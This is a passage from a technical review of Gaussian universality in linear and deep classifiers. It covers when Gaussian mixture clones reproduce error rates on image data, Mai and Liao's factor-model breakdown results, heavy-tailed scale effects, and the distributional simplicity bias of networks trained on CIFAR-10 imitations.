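A mixture with one Gaussian per class removes one weakness of this model by giving each label its own mean and covariance. This may explain why the later comparisons on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST succeeded for logistic regression. But Loureiro and colleagues did not repeat the CIFAR-10 test with the mixture, so their results don't show whether it would have predicted that curve.

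### Random features and generated images

In *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) studied inputs that a generative network produces from Gaussian noise. Under their Gaussian equivalence, a suitably chosen Gaussian model gives the same training and test errors as these inputs. For single-layer generators, they proved that this holds under certain conditions and showed how fast the distributions converge. They then derived closed equations for two-layer networks trained by one-pass SGD, and for methods that use fixed features or kernels and train on the whole training set. For deep generators, they supported the equivalence with experiments.

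Random features show how a nonlinear layer can have a Gaussian equivalent. Let u be a standard Gaussian input to the activation function σ, and write

σ(u) = κ₀ + κ₁u + remainder, with κ₀ = E[σ(u)] and κ₁ = E[uσ(u)]

The remainder is uncorrelated with u. If the random projections are nearly perpendicular to one another, the remainders of different features are also nearly uncorrelated, so they act like independent noise for a linear classifier trained on the features. For the sign function, κ₀ is 0 and κ₁² is 2/π, so 64% of each feature's variance is linear in the input and the other 36% acts as noise. A linear map with added Gaussian noise turns Gaussian inputs into Gaussian outputs, which gives the equivalent model.

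For a mixture, the same reasoning applies to each cluster separately. Dandi and colleagues proved that random features of a Gaussian mixture behave like another Gaussian mixture in the proportional limit. Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues had relied on this without a full proof in their 2021 analysis of the XOR mixture. The result depends on the limit. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) describes non-universal behaviour of random features under quadratic scaling.

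Dandi and colleagues also tested universality on images from a GAN they had trained on Fashion-MNIST to generate images of a chosen class. They passed the images through 1,176 random features with a tanh activation, then trained ridge and logistic regression to separate even-numbered from odd-numbered classes. The training and test errors were extremely close to those on a matching mixture of ten Gaussians.

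This is good evidence that the theorem applies beyond the cases where its condition has been proved. It is weaker evidence about photographs, because the images were generated from Gaussian noise and the classifier's inputs were random features that each summed hundreds of pixels. Both steps make Gaussian scores more likely.

### When a single Gaussian is enough

Some quantities don't depend on the clusters. The clearest example is the training loss of a classifier trained on random labels, where a coin flip assigns each image to class +1 or −1. The test error is always 50%, but the training loss measures how well the classifier can memorise.

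Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian universality of perceptrons with random labels*, proved that cluster means have no effect on the training loss on random labels in the proportional limit. The result holds for convex losses that stay the same when the score and the label both change sign, as the usual ones do. A classifier gains nothing by shifting the scores of a whole cluster upwards, because this helps the examples labelled +1 and hurts about as many labelled −1. If the clusters share a covariance, the training loss equals that of a single Gaussian with this covariance.

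Gerace and colleagues then gave random labels to real images. They used random features of MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10, and the scattering transform of Fashion-MNIST. On their plots, the training losses for both the squared loss and the hinge loss (used in support vector machines) were indistinguishable from the theoretical values for a single Gaussian.

Not all of these matches are evidence about the images. For the squared loss with a vanishing penalty, the theory predicts a training loss of ½(1 − p/n) for n examples with p features, when n is larger than p. Gerace and colleagues proved this for any Gaussian mixture, but a short argument covers almost any dataset. Least squares projects the n labels onto the p-dimensional space of predictions that the inputs allow. Labels chosen by coin flips favour no direction, so the projection captures a fraction p/n of their squared length on average.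 This requires only that the inputs span all p dimensions, so agreement with the formula follows from linear algebra.

The matches for the hinge loss, and for the squared loss with a finite penalty, are more informative because the theory for these cases assumes equal covariances, which real classes don't have. To test how much this matters, Gerace and colleagues built a mixture of two Gaussians in 900 dimensions, one with most of its variance in directions where the other had almost none. The training loss differed only slightly from that of a single Gaussian. They also observed that the covariances of different image classes look quite similar after random features or the scattering transform, which would make any deviation even smaller.

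Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Are Gaussian Data All You Need?*, replaced the coin-flip labels with labels from a teacher whose weights point in a random direction, so the labels depend on the inputs but are unrelated to the clusters. They calculated that the cluster means again don't affect the errors, and that if the clusters share a covariance, a single Gaussian gives the same training and test errors. With random features of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, both errors followed the Gaussian predictions.

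On raw greyscale CIFAR-10 pixels, the training error of least squares still matched, but the test error clearly deviated. The match in training error again follows from linear algebra. The linear model can reproduce the teacher's rule exactly, so only the label noise contributes to the error, and least squares fits a fraction d/n of that noise whatever the distribution of the inputs. The test error does depend on that distribution. Pesce and colleagues suggest that it deviated because the clusters have different covariances. Non-Gaussian variation within the clusters could have the same effect, and a clone that keeps the covariance of each class would help to distinguish the two explanations.

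The single Gaussian also fails when the labels are related to the clusters. Pesce and colleagues gradually turned the teacher's weights towards the difference between the means of two isotropic clouds, and even a small overlap changed the errors of ridge and logistic regression. In their setting of n/d = 1.2 and λ = 0.7, with a separation of 1 and noiseless labels, their formula for ridge regression gives an error 11% below that of a single isotropic Gaussian when the weights point exactly along this difference.

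This is consistent with the earlier success of a single Gaussian with ridge regression, because the two papers used different covariances. Pesce and colleagues gave their single Gaussian only the covariance within the clusters, whereas Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues used the covariance of the whole dataset, which includes the spread of the means. With that total covariance, a single Gaussian reproduces the 11% reduction exactly. Logistic regression depends on more than second moments, so using the total covariance does not guarantee a match there. In ordinary image classification the label is the class itself, so labels and clusters overlap heavily and a mixture is the safer model.

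Bae and Jeong (2024), in *From Empirical Observations to Universality*, asked whether a single Gaussian can also describe the course of training in a two-layer network. They drew 500 hidden variables from a Gaussian mixture, combined them with fixed weights and took the signs of the results to produce 1,000 inputs. A teacher network computed the labels from the hidden variables, and a student with two hidden neurons learned from the inputs by SGD, one example at a time. With the raw mixture, training differed strongly from the predictions for a single Gaussian. When they first standardised the hidden variables to mean 0 and variance 1, training followed the predictions closely, even for mixtures far from Gaussian.

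Bae and Jeong explain this by arguing that the average output of functions such as the sign depends mainly on the mean and variance of the input. That can't be true in general. The black-and-white pixel, once standardised, is negative in 90% of images, so its average sign is −0.8, while a Gaussian with the same mean and variance has an average sign of 0. A more likely reason is that the sign function acts on weighted sums of 500 hidden variables, and such sums can be nearly Gaussian. Bae and Jeong also used no real images. Their labels came from a teacher rather than the clusters, so the experiment resembles the unrelated-teacher case more than image classification.

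### Why equal errors do not make images Gaussian

Universality concerns what a linear classifier can detect, so it can hold for two very different datasets. For example, a classifier that spreads its weight evenly over the pixels produces nearly the same distribution of scores on images made of 784 independent black-and-white pixels as on Gaussian images with the same means and variances. Yet a rule that checks whether every pixel is exactly black or white can tell the two kinds of image apart perfectly.

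The matches on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST therefore support the claim that, for those tasks and penalties, class means and covariances are enough to predict logistic regression's learning curve to within a small error. These matches do not justify the same prediction for a network that responds to edges and textures.

An error rate is also a coarse test of the classifier's scores, because it measures only how often they fall on the wrong side of the threshold. More mistakes in one class can cancel out fewer in the other. Comparing the full distribution of scores is a stricter test, and MNIST does not always pass it. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) grouped the digits 3 and 6 into one class and 4 and 7 into the other. The scores were clearly non-Gaussian, and predictions that assumed Gaussian scores did not match the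 classifier's measured performance.

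## Which kinds of non-Gaussian data break that match?

A linear classifier's error on non-Gaussian data can differ from its error on the matching Gaussian mixture for two main reasons. The few directions that separate the classes may have non-Gaussian noise, or all the coordinates of an input may share a random scale, as when some photographs have more contrast than others. Non-Gaussian noise in the many remaining directions doesn't cause a difference in high dimensions, because it averages out in the classifier's score.

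### A mixture of independent factors

Mai and Liao (2025), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, studied inputs that are sums of d independent factors. An input with label y = ±1 is

x = Σ_k (y s_k + e_k) v_k

Each v_k is a fixed direction, and each e_k is random noise with mean 0, variance 1 and a symmetric distribution. The first q factors are informative, meaning they have a positive signal s_k and shift with the label. The others have s_k = 0 and contain only noise. The class means are μ and −μ, with μ = Σ s_k v_k, and both classes have covariance K = Σ v_k v_kᵀ. Replacing every e_k with Gaussian noise gives the matching Gaussian mixture.

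Mai and Liao train a linear classifier with a smooth convex loss and a ridge penalty, in the proportional limit with q fixed. They assume that the informative directions are perpendicular to the noise directions. They prove that the score of a new input then has the same distribution as

y m + ψ₁e₁ + … + ψ_q e_q + σz

Here ψ_k measures how much the trained weights rely on informative direction k, m is the sum of the s_kψ_k, and z is a standard Gaussian variable. The term σz stands for all the noise factors together.

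The informative factors stay separate in this formula because training aligns the weights with them. The difference between the class means lies entirely in q directions, so the weights on those directions don't shrink as d grows. The classifier also has small random weights, of order 1/√d, on the noise directions. The many small contributions from these directions add up to a nearly Gaussian sum, while one or two large contributions keep the shape of their original distributions.

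The training and test errors therefore match those of the equivalent Gaussian mixture if and only if the informative factors e₁, …, e_q are Gaussian within each class. The noise factors can have any distribution with bounded fourth moments. For the "only if" part, the proof shows only that non-Gaussian informative factors change the distribution of scores, and two different distributions can still give the same error by coincidence at a particular separation or penalty.

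Dandi and colleagues assumed that scores are Gaussian in each cluster for all weights that training might select, which is hard to check in advance. Mai and Liao's condition concerns only the data, but it applies to a model with known, independent factors, and no such factors are given for photographs.

### One informative factor

Suppose there is a single informative factor, with s₁ = √2, and all the v_k are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. The noise e₁ can be Gaussian, uniform between −√3 and √3, or two-valued (+1 or −1 with equal probability). All three kinds of noise have mean 0 and variance 1, so the three datasets have the same matching Gaussian mixture.

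If the trained weights point at an angle θ from v₁, the classifier makes a mistake when

√2 + e₁ + z tan θ < 0

For a classifier that knows v₁, θ is 0. For the averaging classifier with 600 examples in 200 dimensions, tan θ is about 0.41. The errors are then:

| Noise in the informative factor | v₁ known | Averaging classifier, 600 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 7.9% | 9.5% |
| Uniform | 9.2% | 10.6% |
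| Two-valued | 0% | 7.8% |

Two-valued noise can never outweigh the signal, because its size is always 1 and the signal's is √2. Uniform noise can, and does so more often than Gaussian noise. At a separation of 2, uniform noise would cause no errors, because it never exceeds 1.73, while Gaussian noise would still cause 2.3% errors. So a Gaussian clone can underestimate or overestimate the error from the same kind of noise, depending on how far apart the classes are.

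Mai and Liao simulated this setting with the same signal, 200 dimensions and 600 training examples, and computed the scores of a million new inputs. The scores had the same distribution as in the all-Gaussian mixture when the noise was Gaussian in the informative factor and uniform in the other 199. Swapping the two types of noise changed the shape of the distribution. The theory's predicted densities closely matched the histograms, although the theorem is about infinitely many dimensions.

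In the two-valued case, a mixture with two Gaussians per class would describe the data exactly, because each class consists of two Gaussian clouds, one at each value of e₁. No finite mixture of Gaussians would describe uniform noise exactly.

### Why the loss matters

Non-Gaussian data can change the error because training produces a different classifier, or because the same classifier makes a different number of mistakes on test inputs with a different distribution. To separate these effects, researchers can train one classifier on the real data and another on the Gaussian clone, then test both on real data.

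Mai and Liao proved that these two classifiers perform equally well in the limit if and only if the informative factors are Gaussian or the loss is the square loss (more precisely, if the slope of the loss is a linear function of the score). With the square loss, the distribution of the informative factors therefore doesn't affect training. The classifier's error on data from the distribution it was trained on still differs from the Gaussian prediction, as the last column of the table shows.

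The reason is visible in their formula for the average trained weights. Let h(r) be the strength with which an example pulls on the weights, where r is the score the example would get from a classifier trained without it. Compared with the Gaussian case, each informative direction v_k gains an extra term proportional to

ω_k = E[h e_k] − ψ_k E[h′]

If e_k is Gaussian, integration by parts makes the two terms cancel. If h is linear, as it is for the square loss, they cancel for any e_k with variance 1. If h is nonlinear and e_k is non-Gaussian, a correction that depends on higher cumulants of e_k generally remains.

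When examples far outnumber dimensions, the equations reduce to tan²θ ≈ c d/n, so with a smaller c the classifier needs fewer examples to find the right direction. For the square loss, c is at least 0.5 for all three kinds of noise and approaches 0.5 under a strong penalty. For the logistic loss, c is also at least 0.5 with Gaussian noise, but with two-valued noise it falls to about 0.26 when a weak penalty lets w·v₁ grow to 3, and to 0.085 when w·v₁ grows to 5.

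Half of the examples in this dataset lie 0.41 from the boundary and half lie 2.41 from it. Once the weights are large, the distant half contributes almost nothing to the logistic loss, so training fits the boundary to the near half, which has no spread along v₁. The square loss penalises a score above the target as much as one below it, so the distant examples still influence the fit even though the classifier gets them right.

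Mai and Liao's simulations agree with the theorem. When the data had a two-valued informative factor, a square-loss classifier trained on it and one trained on the matching Gaussian mixture gave indistinguishable scores. With the square hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y w·x)², the scores were very different. The two simulations also differed in size (100 and 600 training examples), so they don't isolate the effect of the loss, but the theorem holds for any fixed ratio of examples to dimensions.

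Another simulation used 800 examples, 200 dimensions and two informative factors, with a range of penalties. On the Gaussian mixture, the logistic loss did no better than the square loss, as expected from earlier proofs that the square loss is optimal there. When one informative factor took only two values, the logistic loss was more accurate than the square loss, even with the square loss at its best penalty. A researcher who chose the square loss based on the Gaussian-mixture results would therefore be using the less accurate loss for this data.

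### Beyond independent factors

*Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* extends the condition to data without independent factors. Let w̄ be the average of the trained weights over many possible training sets. The score of a new input x then behaves like

w̄·x + αz

where αz is Gaussian and comes from the randomness of the training set. The sum is Gaussian exactly when w̄·x is, so one only has to examine the data along a single direction. Mai and Liao's equations are a special case. The general result is less secure than theirs, because it rests on an unproved extension of a theorem about Gaussian matrices. It also assumes that the trained weights themselves vary in a Gaussian way from one training set to another.

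For classes with means ±μ, a shared Gaussian covariance K and a ridge penalty λ, w̄ is proportional to (λI + νK)⁻¹μ for some positive number ν. Its direction lies between the difference of the class means and the linear discriminant, so when the noise is anisotropic, the direction that matters is generally not the line between the means.

The same paper applied the formula to an MNIST task with digits 3 and 6 in one class and 4 and 7 in the other, where the scores are not Gaussian. The formula closely matched the actual scores and accuracy, but replacing the images with Gaussian data of the same mean and covariance clearly changed the accuracy. Each class contains two digits, so its scores may have two peaks, much like those produced by the two-valued factor. Repeating the test with one Gaussian per digit would show whether anything else contributes to the difference.

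### Two pairs of Fashion-MNIST classes

Mai and Liao also looked for these effects in real images. They estimated the informative factors of Fashion-MNIST with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of largest variance. They then plotted the first two components for each class. The distributions were highly asymmetric for coats and sandals but much closer to Gaussian for dresses and sneakers.

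They trained classifiers on 512 examples with the square, logistic and square hinge losses over a range of penalties. The results followed the pattern of the theorem:

| | Coats against sandals | Dresses against sneakers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on images and on the clone | Different for all three losses | Close for all three losses |
| Training on the clone instead of images, tested on images | Same accuracy only for the square loss | Similar accuracy for all three losses |
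| Best choice of loss | Square loss worse than the others | Little difference |

The first column suggests that classifiers trained with the logistic and square hinge losses learned something from the coat and sandal images beyond their means and covariances. Mai and Liao plotted accuracies between roughly 96% and 100%, so the gaps were at most a few percentage points, but near 98% accuracy one percentage point is about half of all mistakes.

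This illustrates the theory more than it tests its predictive power, because it covers only two of the 45 possible pairs of classes. The theorem also assumes symmetric noise, but the noise in the coat and sandal images is clearly not symmetric, and the directions of largest variance may not be the ones that separate the classes. A stronger test would predict the size of the mismatch for all 45 pairs before training any classifiers.

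### When every input has its own scale

In the factor model, the noise factors average out because they are independent. They don't average out if one random number multiplies them all. Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo (2023), in *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions*, studied such data:

x = yμ + √Δ z

Here z is a standard Gaussian vector, and Δ is a positive random number drawn separately for each input. The noise is Gaussian for a fixed Δ, but over the whole class it has heavier tails than a Gaussian because a few inputs have a very large Δ.

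For a classifier that knows the direction of μ, the error is the average of Φ(−‖μ‖/√Δ) over the distribution of Δ. Adomaityte and colleagues drew Δ from an inverse-gamma distribution, whose shape parameter a controls the tails. At a = 2, with the average of Δ fixed at 1, about 74% of inputs have less noise than average and the rest have more, some of them much more. The class covariance is the identity, as in the Gaussian case, but the errors differ:

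| ‖μ‖ | Gaussian noise | Random scale, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 11.5% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.66% |

When the classes overlap a lot, the random scale helps because most points are closer to their class mean than Gaussian points would be. When the classes are far apart, only extreme points cross the boundary, and heavy tails produce more of them.

Adomaityte and colleagues derived equations for trained classifiers with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and confirmed them in simulations with 1,000 dimensions. At ‖μ‖ = 1, heavy-tailed classes with finite variance gave a lower test error than Gaussian classes with the same covariance, for both the square and the logistic loss. This advantage does not hold at every separation (see the table). In a second experiment, they mixed Gaussian noise with noise of infinite variance,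 and the error rose. This mixture has no Gaussian clone because it has no finite covariance to match.

Unlike the non-Gaussian factors of Mai and Liao, the random scale also changes what the square loss learns. An input with a large Δ is a long vector, so a small change in the weights can fit it. In the equations for the square loss, the input's influence shrinks by a factor 1/(1 + vΔ), where v is a positive number that falls towards zero as the penalty grows. A moderate penalty therefore gives noisy examples less weight than clean ones, while a very strong penalty weights all examples equally. This explains why the best penalty was finite for two equally common heavy-tailed classes but is infinite for isotropic Gaussian classes.

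Regression depends on scale in the same way. *On the impact of predictor geometry* (El Karoui, 2018) studies inputs made of independent coordinates multiplied by a random scale. According to Mai and Liao's summary, the error depends on the distribution of the scale but not on that of the coordinates. An earlier paper, *The spectrum of kernel random matrices* (2010), gives a geometric reason. Standard high-dimensional models assume, often implicitly, that all data vectors have nearly the same length and so lie close to a sphere. A random scale makes the lengths vary without changing the angles between vectors.

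### Contrast in photographs

Photographs vary in contrast. *Asymptotic scaling properties of the posterior mean and variance* (2017) describes a standard model of small image patches, the Gaussian scale mixture, in which a single contrast variable multiplies a Gaussian combination of local features. In *Shaping the distribution of neural responses with interneurons* (2024), the distribution of an oriented filter's responses to natural photographs had heavy tails, and its width and shape varied from image to image.

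Unlike Δ, contrast multiplies the difference between the classes as well as the noise. Suppose that, after subtracting the average brightness, an image is x = a(yμ + z), where the contrast a is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability and ‖μ‖ = 2. Multiplying by a does not change the sign of μ·x, so a classifier that uses this sign has an error rate of 2.3% at either contrast. A Gaussian clone has the same class means, but the variation in contrast becomes extra noise. Each class in the clone has a standard deviation of 1.5 along μ, so the lowest possible error is Φ(−2/1.5), or 9.1%, about four times the error on the original data.

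Dividing each image by its own standard deviation removes this overall scale but not differences in contrast between parts of an image. *The local low-dimensionality of natural images* (2014) notes that the variance of natural images fluctuates from place to place. Adomaityte and colleagues tested their equations only on synthetic data, so their results don't show how much of the mismatch on photographs comes from contrast.

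### How to test an image dataset

These results suggest a test that a researcher could run before relying on a Gaussian clone:

1. Train the classifier on several separate subsets of the images and average the weights. The average approximates w̄. A single set of trained weights would be less suitable, because its random part adds Gaussian noise to the scores and hides their shape.
2. Project images that were not used for training onto the averaged weights. For each class, compare the distribution of these scores with a Gaussian, looking at skewness, kurtosis and the part near the decision threshold, where the mistakes occur.
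3. Repeat both steps on the Gaussian clone, to see how much deviation arises by chance. With 1,000 test images per class, the sampling error is about 0.08 for skewness and 0.15 for kurtosis.
4. Train one classifier on images and one on the clone, and test both on images. This should be done with the logistic loss, since the square loss can give the same classifier even when the informative directions are not Gaussian.

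If the scores are not Gaussian, the lengths of the data vectors help identify the cause. *Concentration of measure and spectra of random matrices* (2009) recommends plotting histograms of these lengths, and of the angles between vectors, before using standard high-dimensional formulas. For images, the raw lengths are a poor guide because a few high-variance directions dominate them even in a Gaussian clone.

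It is better to subtract the class mean and divide each direction by its standard deviation before measuring an image's squared length. For Gaussian data in 3,072 dimensions, the squared length then varies by only about 2.6%. If it varies much more across real images than across clone images processed the same way, that would suggest a shared scale such as contrast. If the lengths match but the scores along w̄ are still not Gaussian, the informative directions themselves are the more likely cause, and using several Gaussians per class may help.

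## How long does a deep network trained on images behave as if they were Gaussian?

A deep network trained on a Gaussian clone of CIFAR-10 can classify real photographs as accurately as one trained on the photographs themselves, but only for about the first 50 of 78,000 training steps. Refinetti and colleagues reported this in 2023 and attributed it to a distributional simplicity bias, in which networks trained by SGD first tell classes apart by low-order statistics, such as means and covariances, and start to use higher-order statistics later. Experiments with other methods have since found the same sequence, and also show that low-order statistics continue to influence a network long after step 50.

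### A single neuron on rectangular classes

The order of learning is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, because one can calculate which statistics affect its weights at each stage. Refinetti and colleagues used two equally likely classes, each with its own rectangle. An input's first two coordinates are drawn uniformly from the rectangle for its class, and the other coordinates are standard Gaussian noise. A horizontal line separates the rectangles, so a classifier can label every input correctly using only the second coordinate.

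Suppose each rectangle is 4 wide and 2 high, centred at μ = (1, 1) for class +1 and at −μ for class −1. Within each class, the first coordinate has variance 4/3 and the second 1/3.

The classifier is a single neuron with output f(s), where s = w·x and f is an S-shaped function. With the squared error and a very small learning rate, its weights follow the average gradient:

dw/dt = η E[(y − f(s)) f′(s) x]

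Expanding f in powers of s turns this into a sum over orders k = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

dw/dt = η Σ_k E[(b_k y − a_k) sᵏ x]

The constants a_k and b_k come from the Taylor series of f. The product sᵏx multiplies k + 1 input values together, so each order adds one more moment of the data.

When the weights are small, the term with k = 0 dominates. The inputs average to zero over both classes, so this term equals b₀μ. The weights therefore grow along the difference of the class means.

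The term with k = 1 adds the second moment, which is K + μμᵀ in both classes. The first two orders cancel when a₁(K + μμᵀ)w = b₀μ. Since μμᵀw is a multiple of μ, Kw must also be a multiple of μ. The weights therefore converge to the direction K⁻¹μ, the linear discriminant.

The rectangles are symmetric about their centres, so their mean and covariance determine their third moments, and the k = 2 term changes nothing.

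At k = 3, the fourth moments enter, and here the rectangles differ from Gaussians with the same mean and covariance. The weights now settle where

c₁μ = c₂Kw + c₃κ₄(w, w, w)

The last term is the vector obtained by multiplying the within-class fourth cumulant by w three times. It is zero for a Gaussian mixture, so the solution is again the linear discriminant. For the rectangles, the first correction to the linear discriminant w₁ is proportional to −K⁻¹κ₄(w₁, w₁, w₁). In the example, w₁ points along (0.25, 1) and the correction points along (0.06, 1), much closer to the perfect rule (0, 1).

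| Rule | Weights | Error on rectangles | Error on matching Gaussians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 1) | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| Linear discriminant | (0.25, 1) | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Second coordinate only | (0, 1) | 0% | 4.2% |

The last column shows why a neuron trained on a Gaussian clone stops at the linear discriminant. On Gaussian data, moving on to the rule that classifies the rectangles perfectly would increase the error.

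Refinetti and colleagues treated c₃ as a small positive constant and did not solve for it, so their calculation gives the direction of the correction but not its size. They filled this gap with simulations. They trained one neuron on the rectangles, one on a clone with isotropic Gaussians and one on a clone with the right covariances, and tested all three on the rectangles. At first the three neurons had equal errors. The one trained on the isotropic clone then stopped improving at the difference of means, and the one trained on the clone with the right covariances stopped at the linear discriminant. The neuron trained on the rectangles kept improving until it reached zero error.

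This neuron's boundary is always a straight line, so as more statistics influence its training, the line improves but the function doesn't become more complex. The number of training examples has a similar effect to training time. With few examples, the neuron reached the same error on the rectangles whether it had trained on rectangles or on matching Gaussians.

### Four imitations of CIFAR-10

For deep networks, this expansion breaks down early in training, so Refinetti and colleagues turned to experiments. They trained the same network on real images and on a series of imitations, each of which kept more of the real images' statistics than the last. They tested every network on real CIFAR-10 images. If a network trained on an imitation is as accurate as the one trained on real images at the same point in training, the statistics missing from the imitation haven't yet improved accuracy.

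Two of the four imitations were their isotropic clone, which matches only the class means, and their Gaussian clone, which also matches the covariances. The other two came from generative networks:

- The GAN clone comes from ten GANs, one trained on each class.
- The diffusion clone is an existing dataset called cifar5m. Its images come from a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step, and a separate classifier supplied the labels.

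The Gaussian clone treats each colour channel separately, so it has the correlations between pixels within a channel but none between channels, although the three channels of a photograph usually brighten and darken together. It matches only about 1.6 million of the 4.7 million distinct entries in the covariance of a class. A clone with the full covariance might match the real images for longer, and so might one without clipped pixel values.

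The GAN clone needed care because GANs trained with the original algorithm produced attractive pictures with the wrong covariances and sometimes the wrong means. With an improved version, the Wasserstein GAN, both statistics converged towards those of the real images. A network with 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 80% of the resulting pictures.

The diffusion clone, cifar5m, is closer still to the original CIFAR-10. A ResNet18 (the 18-layer convolutional network from the flip test) reaches 95% accuracy on real images when trained on CIFAR-10 and 89% when trained on cifar5m.

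Refinetti and colleagues trained five kinds of network:

- a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, which received greyscale images
- LeNet, the small convolutional network from the comparison of two and ten Gaussians
- ResNet18 and DenseNet121, two deep convolutional networks
- a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and has no convolutions

Each network started from the same weights on every dataset, and three runs differed in the order of the images and in the random crops and flips. All networks except the fully connected one used batches of 128 images, momentum, and a learning rate that started at 0.005 and fell over 200 passes through the data.

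### 50, 1,000 and 2,000 steps

For ResNet18, each closer imitation kept pace with the real images for longer:

| Training data | Steps with matching accuracy | Passes through the data | Share of all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian clone | about 50 | 0.13 | 0.06% |
| GAN clone | about 1,000 | 2.6 | 1.3% |
| Diffusion clone | about 2,000 | 5.1 | 2.6% |

The other four architectures learned in the same order. This matters most for the vision transformer, because it rules out convolutions as the cause.

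The Gaussian result is easy to interpret because the clone contains only means and covariances. The other two rows are harder to interpret because nobody set the higher cumulants of the GAN and diffusion images. They show that reproducing the network's behavior takes more realistic data as training proceeds, but not that the network learns third cumulants before fourth ones.

One detail of the GAN and diffusion results counts against a strict order-by-order account. The two sets of images probably differ in their third and fourth cumulants, so if a network began to use all the third cumulants at step 50, its accuracy after that should depend on which clone it had trained on. But the two accuracy curves stayed together for hundreds more steps. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that only a small part of each cumulant matters at that stage.

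The fully connected network ended up more accurate on real images after training on the Gaussian clone than after training on the GAN clone, so precise means and covariances helped this network more than approximate higher-order structure did. LeNet ended up more accurate after training on the GAN clone.

Random starting weights might cause the early match. A hidden neuron with random weights adds up many pixels, and by the central limit theorem such a sum is nearly Gaussian whatever the pixels look like. To test this, Refinetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet, so its weights were large and strongly correlated. It learned faster and reached 88% accuracy, compared with 85% from a random start. The imitations again fell behind in the same order, so random weights can't be the whole explanation.

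The early departure from the Gaussian clone probably does not mean that the network was starting to distinguish several clusters within each class. If it were, the mixture of ten Gaussians should have matched the real images for longer than the mixture of two, but in the earlier comparison both fell behind after the same number of steps.

### Training on photographs, testing on synthetic images

In 2024, Belrose and colleagues reversed the design by training networks on real images and testing them on synthetic ones throughout training. This tests more directly what an ordinary network responds to, since its training data are unaltered.

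They motivate the bias by expanding a network's loss L around the mean input. For a single pixel with mean μ, the average loss is

E[L(x)] = L(μ) + (1/2) L″(μ) E[(x − μ)²] + (1/6) L‴(μ) E[(x − μ)³] + …

For the black-and-white pixel from earlier, which is white in a tenth of the images, the factors in front of the second, third and fourth derivatives are 0.045, 0.012 and 0.0027. Higher moments therefore matter little unless the higher derivatives are large, and training may need time to make them large. This is only an intuition. An image also has many more high-order moments than low-order ones, and the expansion doesn't strictly apply to networks with ReLU, whose derivative jumps at zero.

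A network that uses only means and covariances should pass both tests described earlier, one on altered photographs and one on synthetic images.

For the first test, Belrose and colleagues grafted the statistics of one class onto images of another with a method from optimal transport, the theory of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost. To give images of class A the mean and covariance of class B, they applied

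T(x) = μ_B + M(x − μ_A), with M = K_A^(−1/2) (K_A^(1/2) K_B K_A^(1/2))^(1/2) K_A^(−1/2)

If the two covariances have the same axes, M multiplies the deviation along each axis by the ratio of class B's standard deviation to class A's. Many linear maps would produce class B's covariance, but M changes the images least, measured by the average squared change in pixel values. Ten classes need 90 such maps, one for each ordered pair.

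A gentler edit changes each pixel value separately. If a pixel is brighter than 70% of the values at its position in class A, it gets the value that is brighter than 70% of those at the same position in class B. This changes the class mean but mostly preserves the correlations between pixels. When Belrose and colleagues applied it to a photograph of a Pekinese dog, with goldfish as the target class, the fur turned reddish and the grass darker, but the picture was still clearly of a dog.

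For the second test, they generated images with the highest possible entropy given the statistics they wanted to keep. To keep only first-order information, they drew each pixel independently from its own distribution in the class. To keep means and covariances, they sampled from a Gaussian or used the range-limited method, which needs no clipping. They also made range-limited samples that match the third-order statistics. The table of third-order statistics for 64 by 64 colour images would fill nearly eight terabytes, so they computed only a slice of it at each optimisation step. Generating these samples still took 36 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about a minute for the second-order version.

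### A peak near step 512

Belrose and colleagues trained ConvNeXt V2, a convolutional network, and Swin Transformer V2, each in several sizes, for 65,536 steps with batches of 128. As a check, they also trained RegNet-Y, another convolutional network, with a different optimiser and learning-rate schedule.

The experiment measured how often a network assigned an edited CIFAR-10 image to the target class. Random guessing gives 10%, and a network that still recognizes the original class should score far lower. Between about step 16 and step 4,096, all the networks tended to classify the pixel-edited images as the target class. The effect peaked at step 512, after 1.3 passes through the data and less than 1% of training. When the edit grafted on both the mean and the covariance, ConvNeXt chose the target class for more than 40% of images, peaking at step 1,024. A network this early in training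 misclassifies many real images, so even one that relied entirely on means and covariances would score well below 100%.

The order was the same for the maximum-entropy images. Accuracy peaked earlier and at a lower level on images with independent pixels than on Gaussian images. On some datasets, networks early in training were more accurate on images with independent pixels than on real ones. A likely reason is that independent fluctuations largely cancel when a network adds up many pixels. If 16 neighbouring pixels all vary together, their sum has four times the standard deviation of the sum of 16 independent ones, so the class mean is harder to detect in a real image.

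Later in training, the networks lost the ability to classify the synthetic images, and their accuracy often fell below 10%. The size of the network made little difference to this rise and fall, but the dataset mattered:

| Dataset | Accuracy on synthetic images |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rises early, then falls |
| CIFARNet | Same pattern, with a lower peak on second-order images |
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Rises early and falls only a little |
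| Street View House Numbers | Never above chance on first-order images |

Belrose and colleagues built the CIFARNet dataset from ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. It has 200,000 photographs of 64 by 64 pixels in ten classes similar to those of CIFAR-10. The lower peak on CIFARNet may mean that networks start using higher-order statistics sooner when images have more pixels.

For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, images sampled from Gaussians with each class's mean and covariance look realistic, so a fully trained network still recognises them. House numbers, by contrast, come in many colours and fonts. If a digit is sometimes light on dark and sometimes dark on light, its average image is nearly blank, so the class mean is of little use. The first statistic a network can use therefore depends on the data and need not be the mean.

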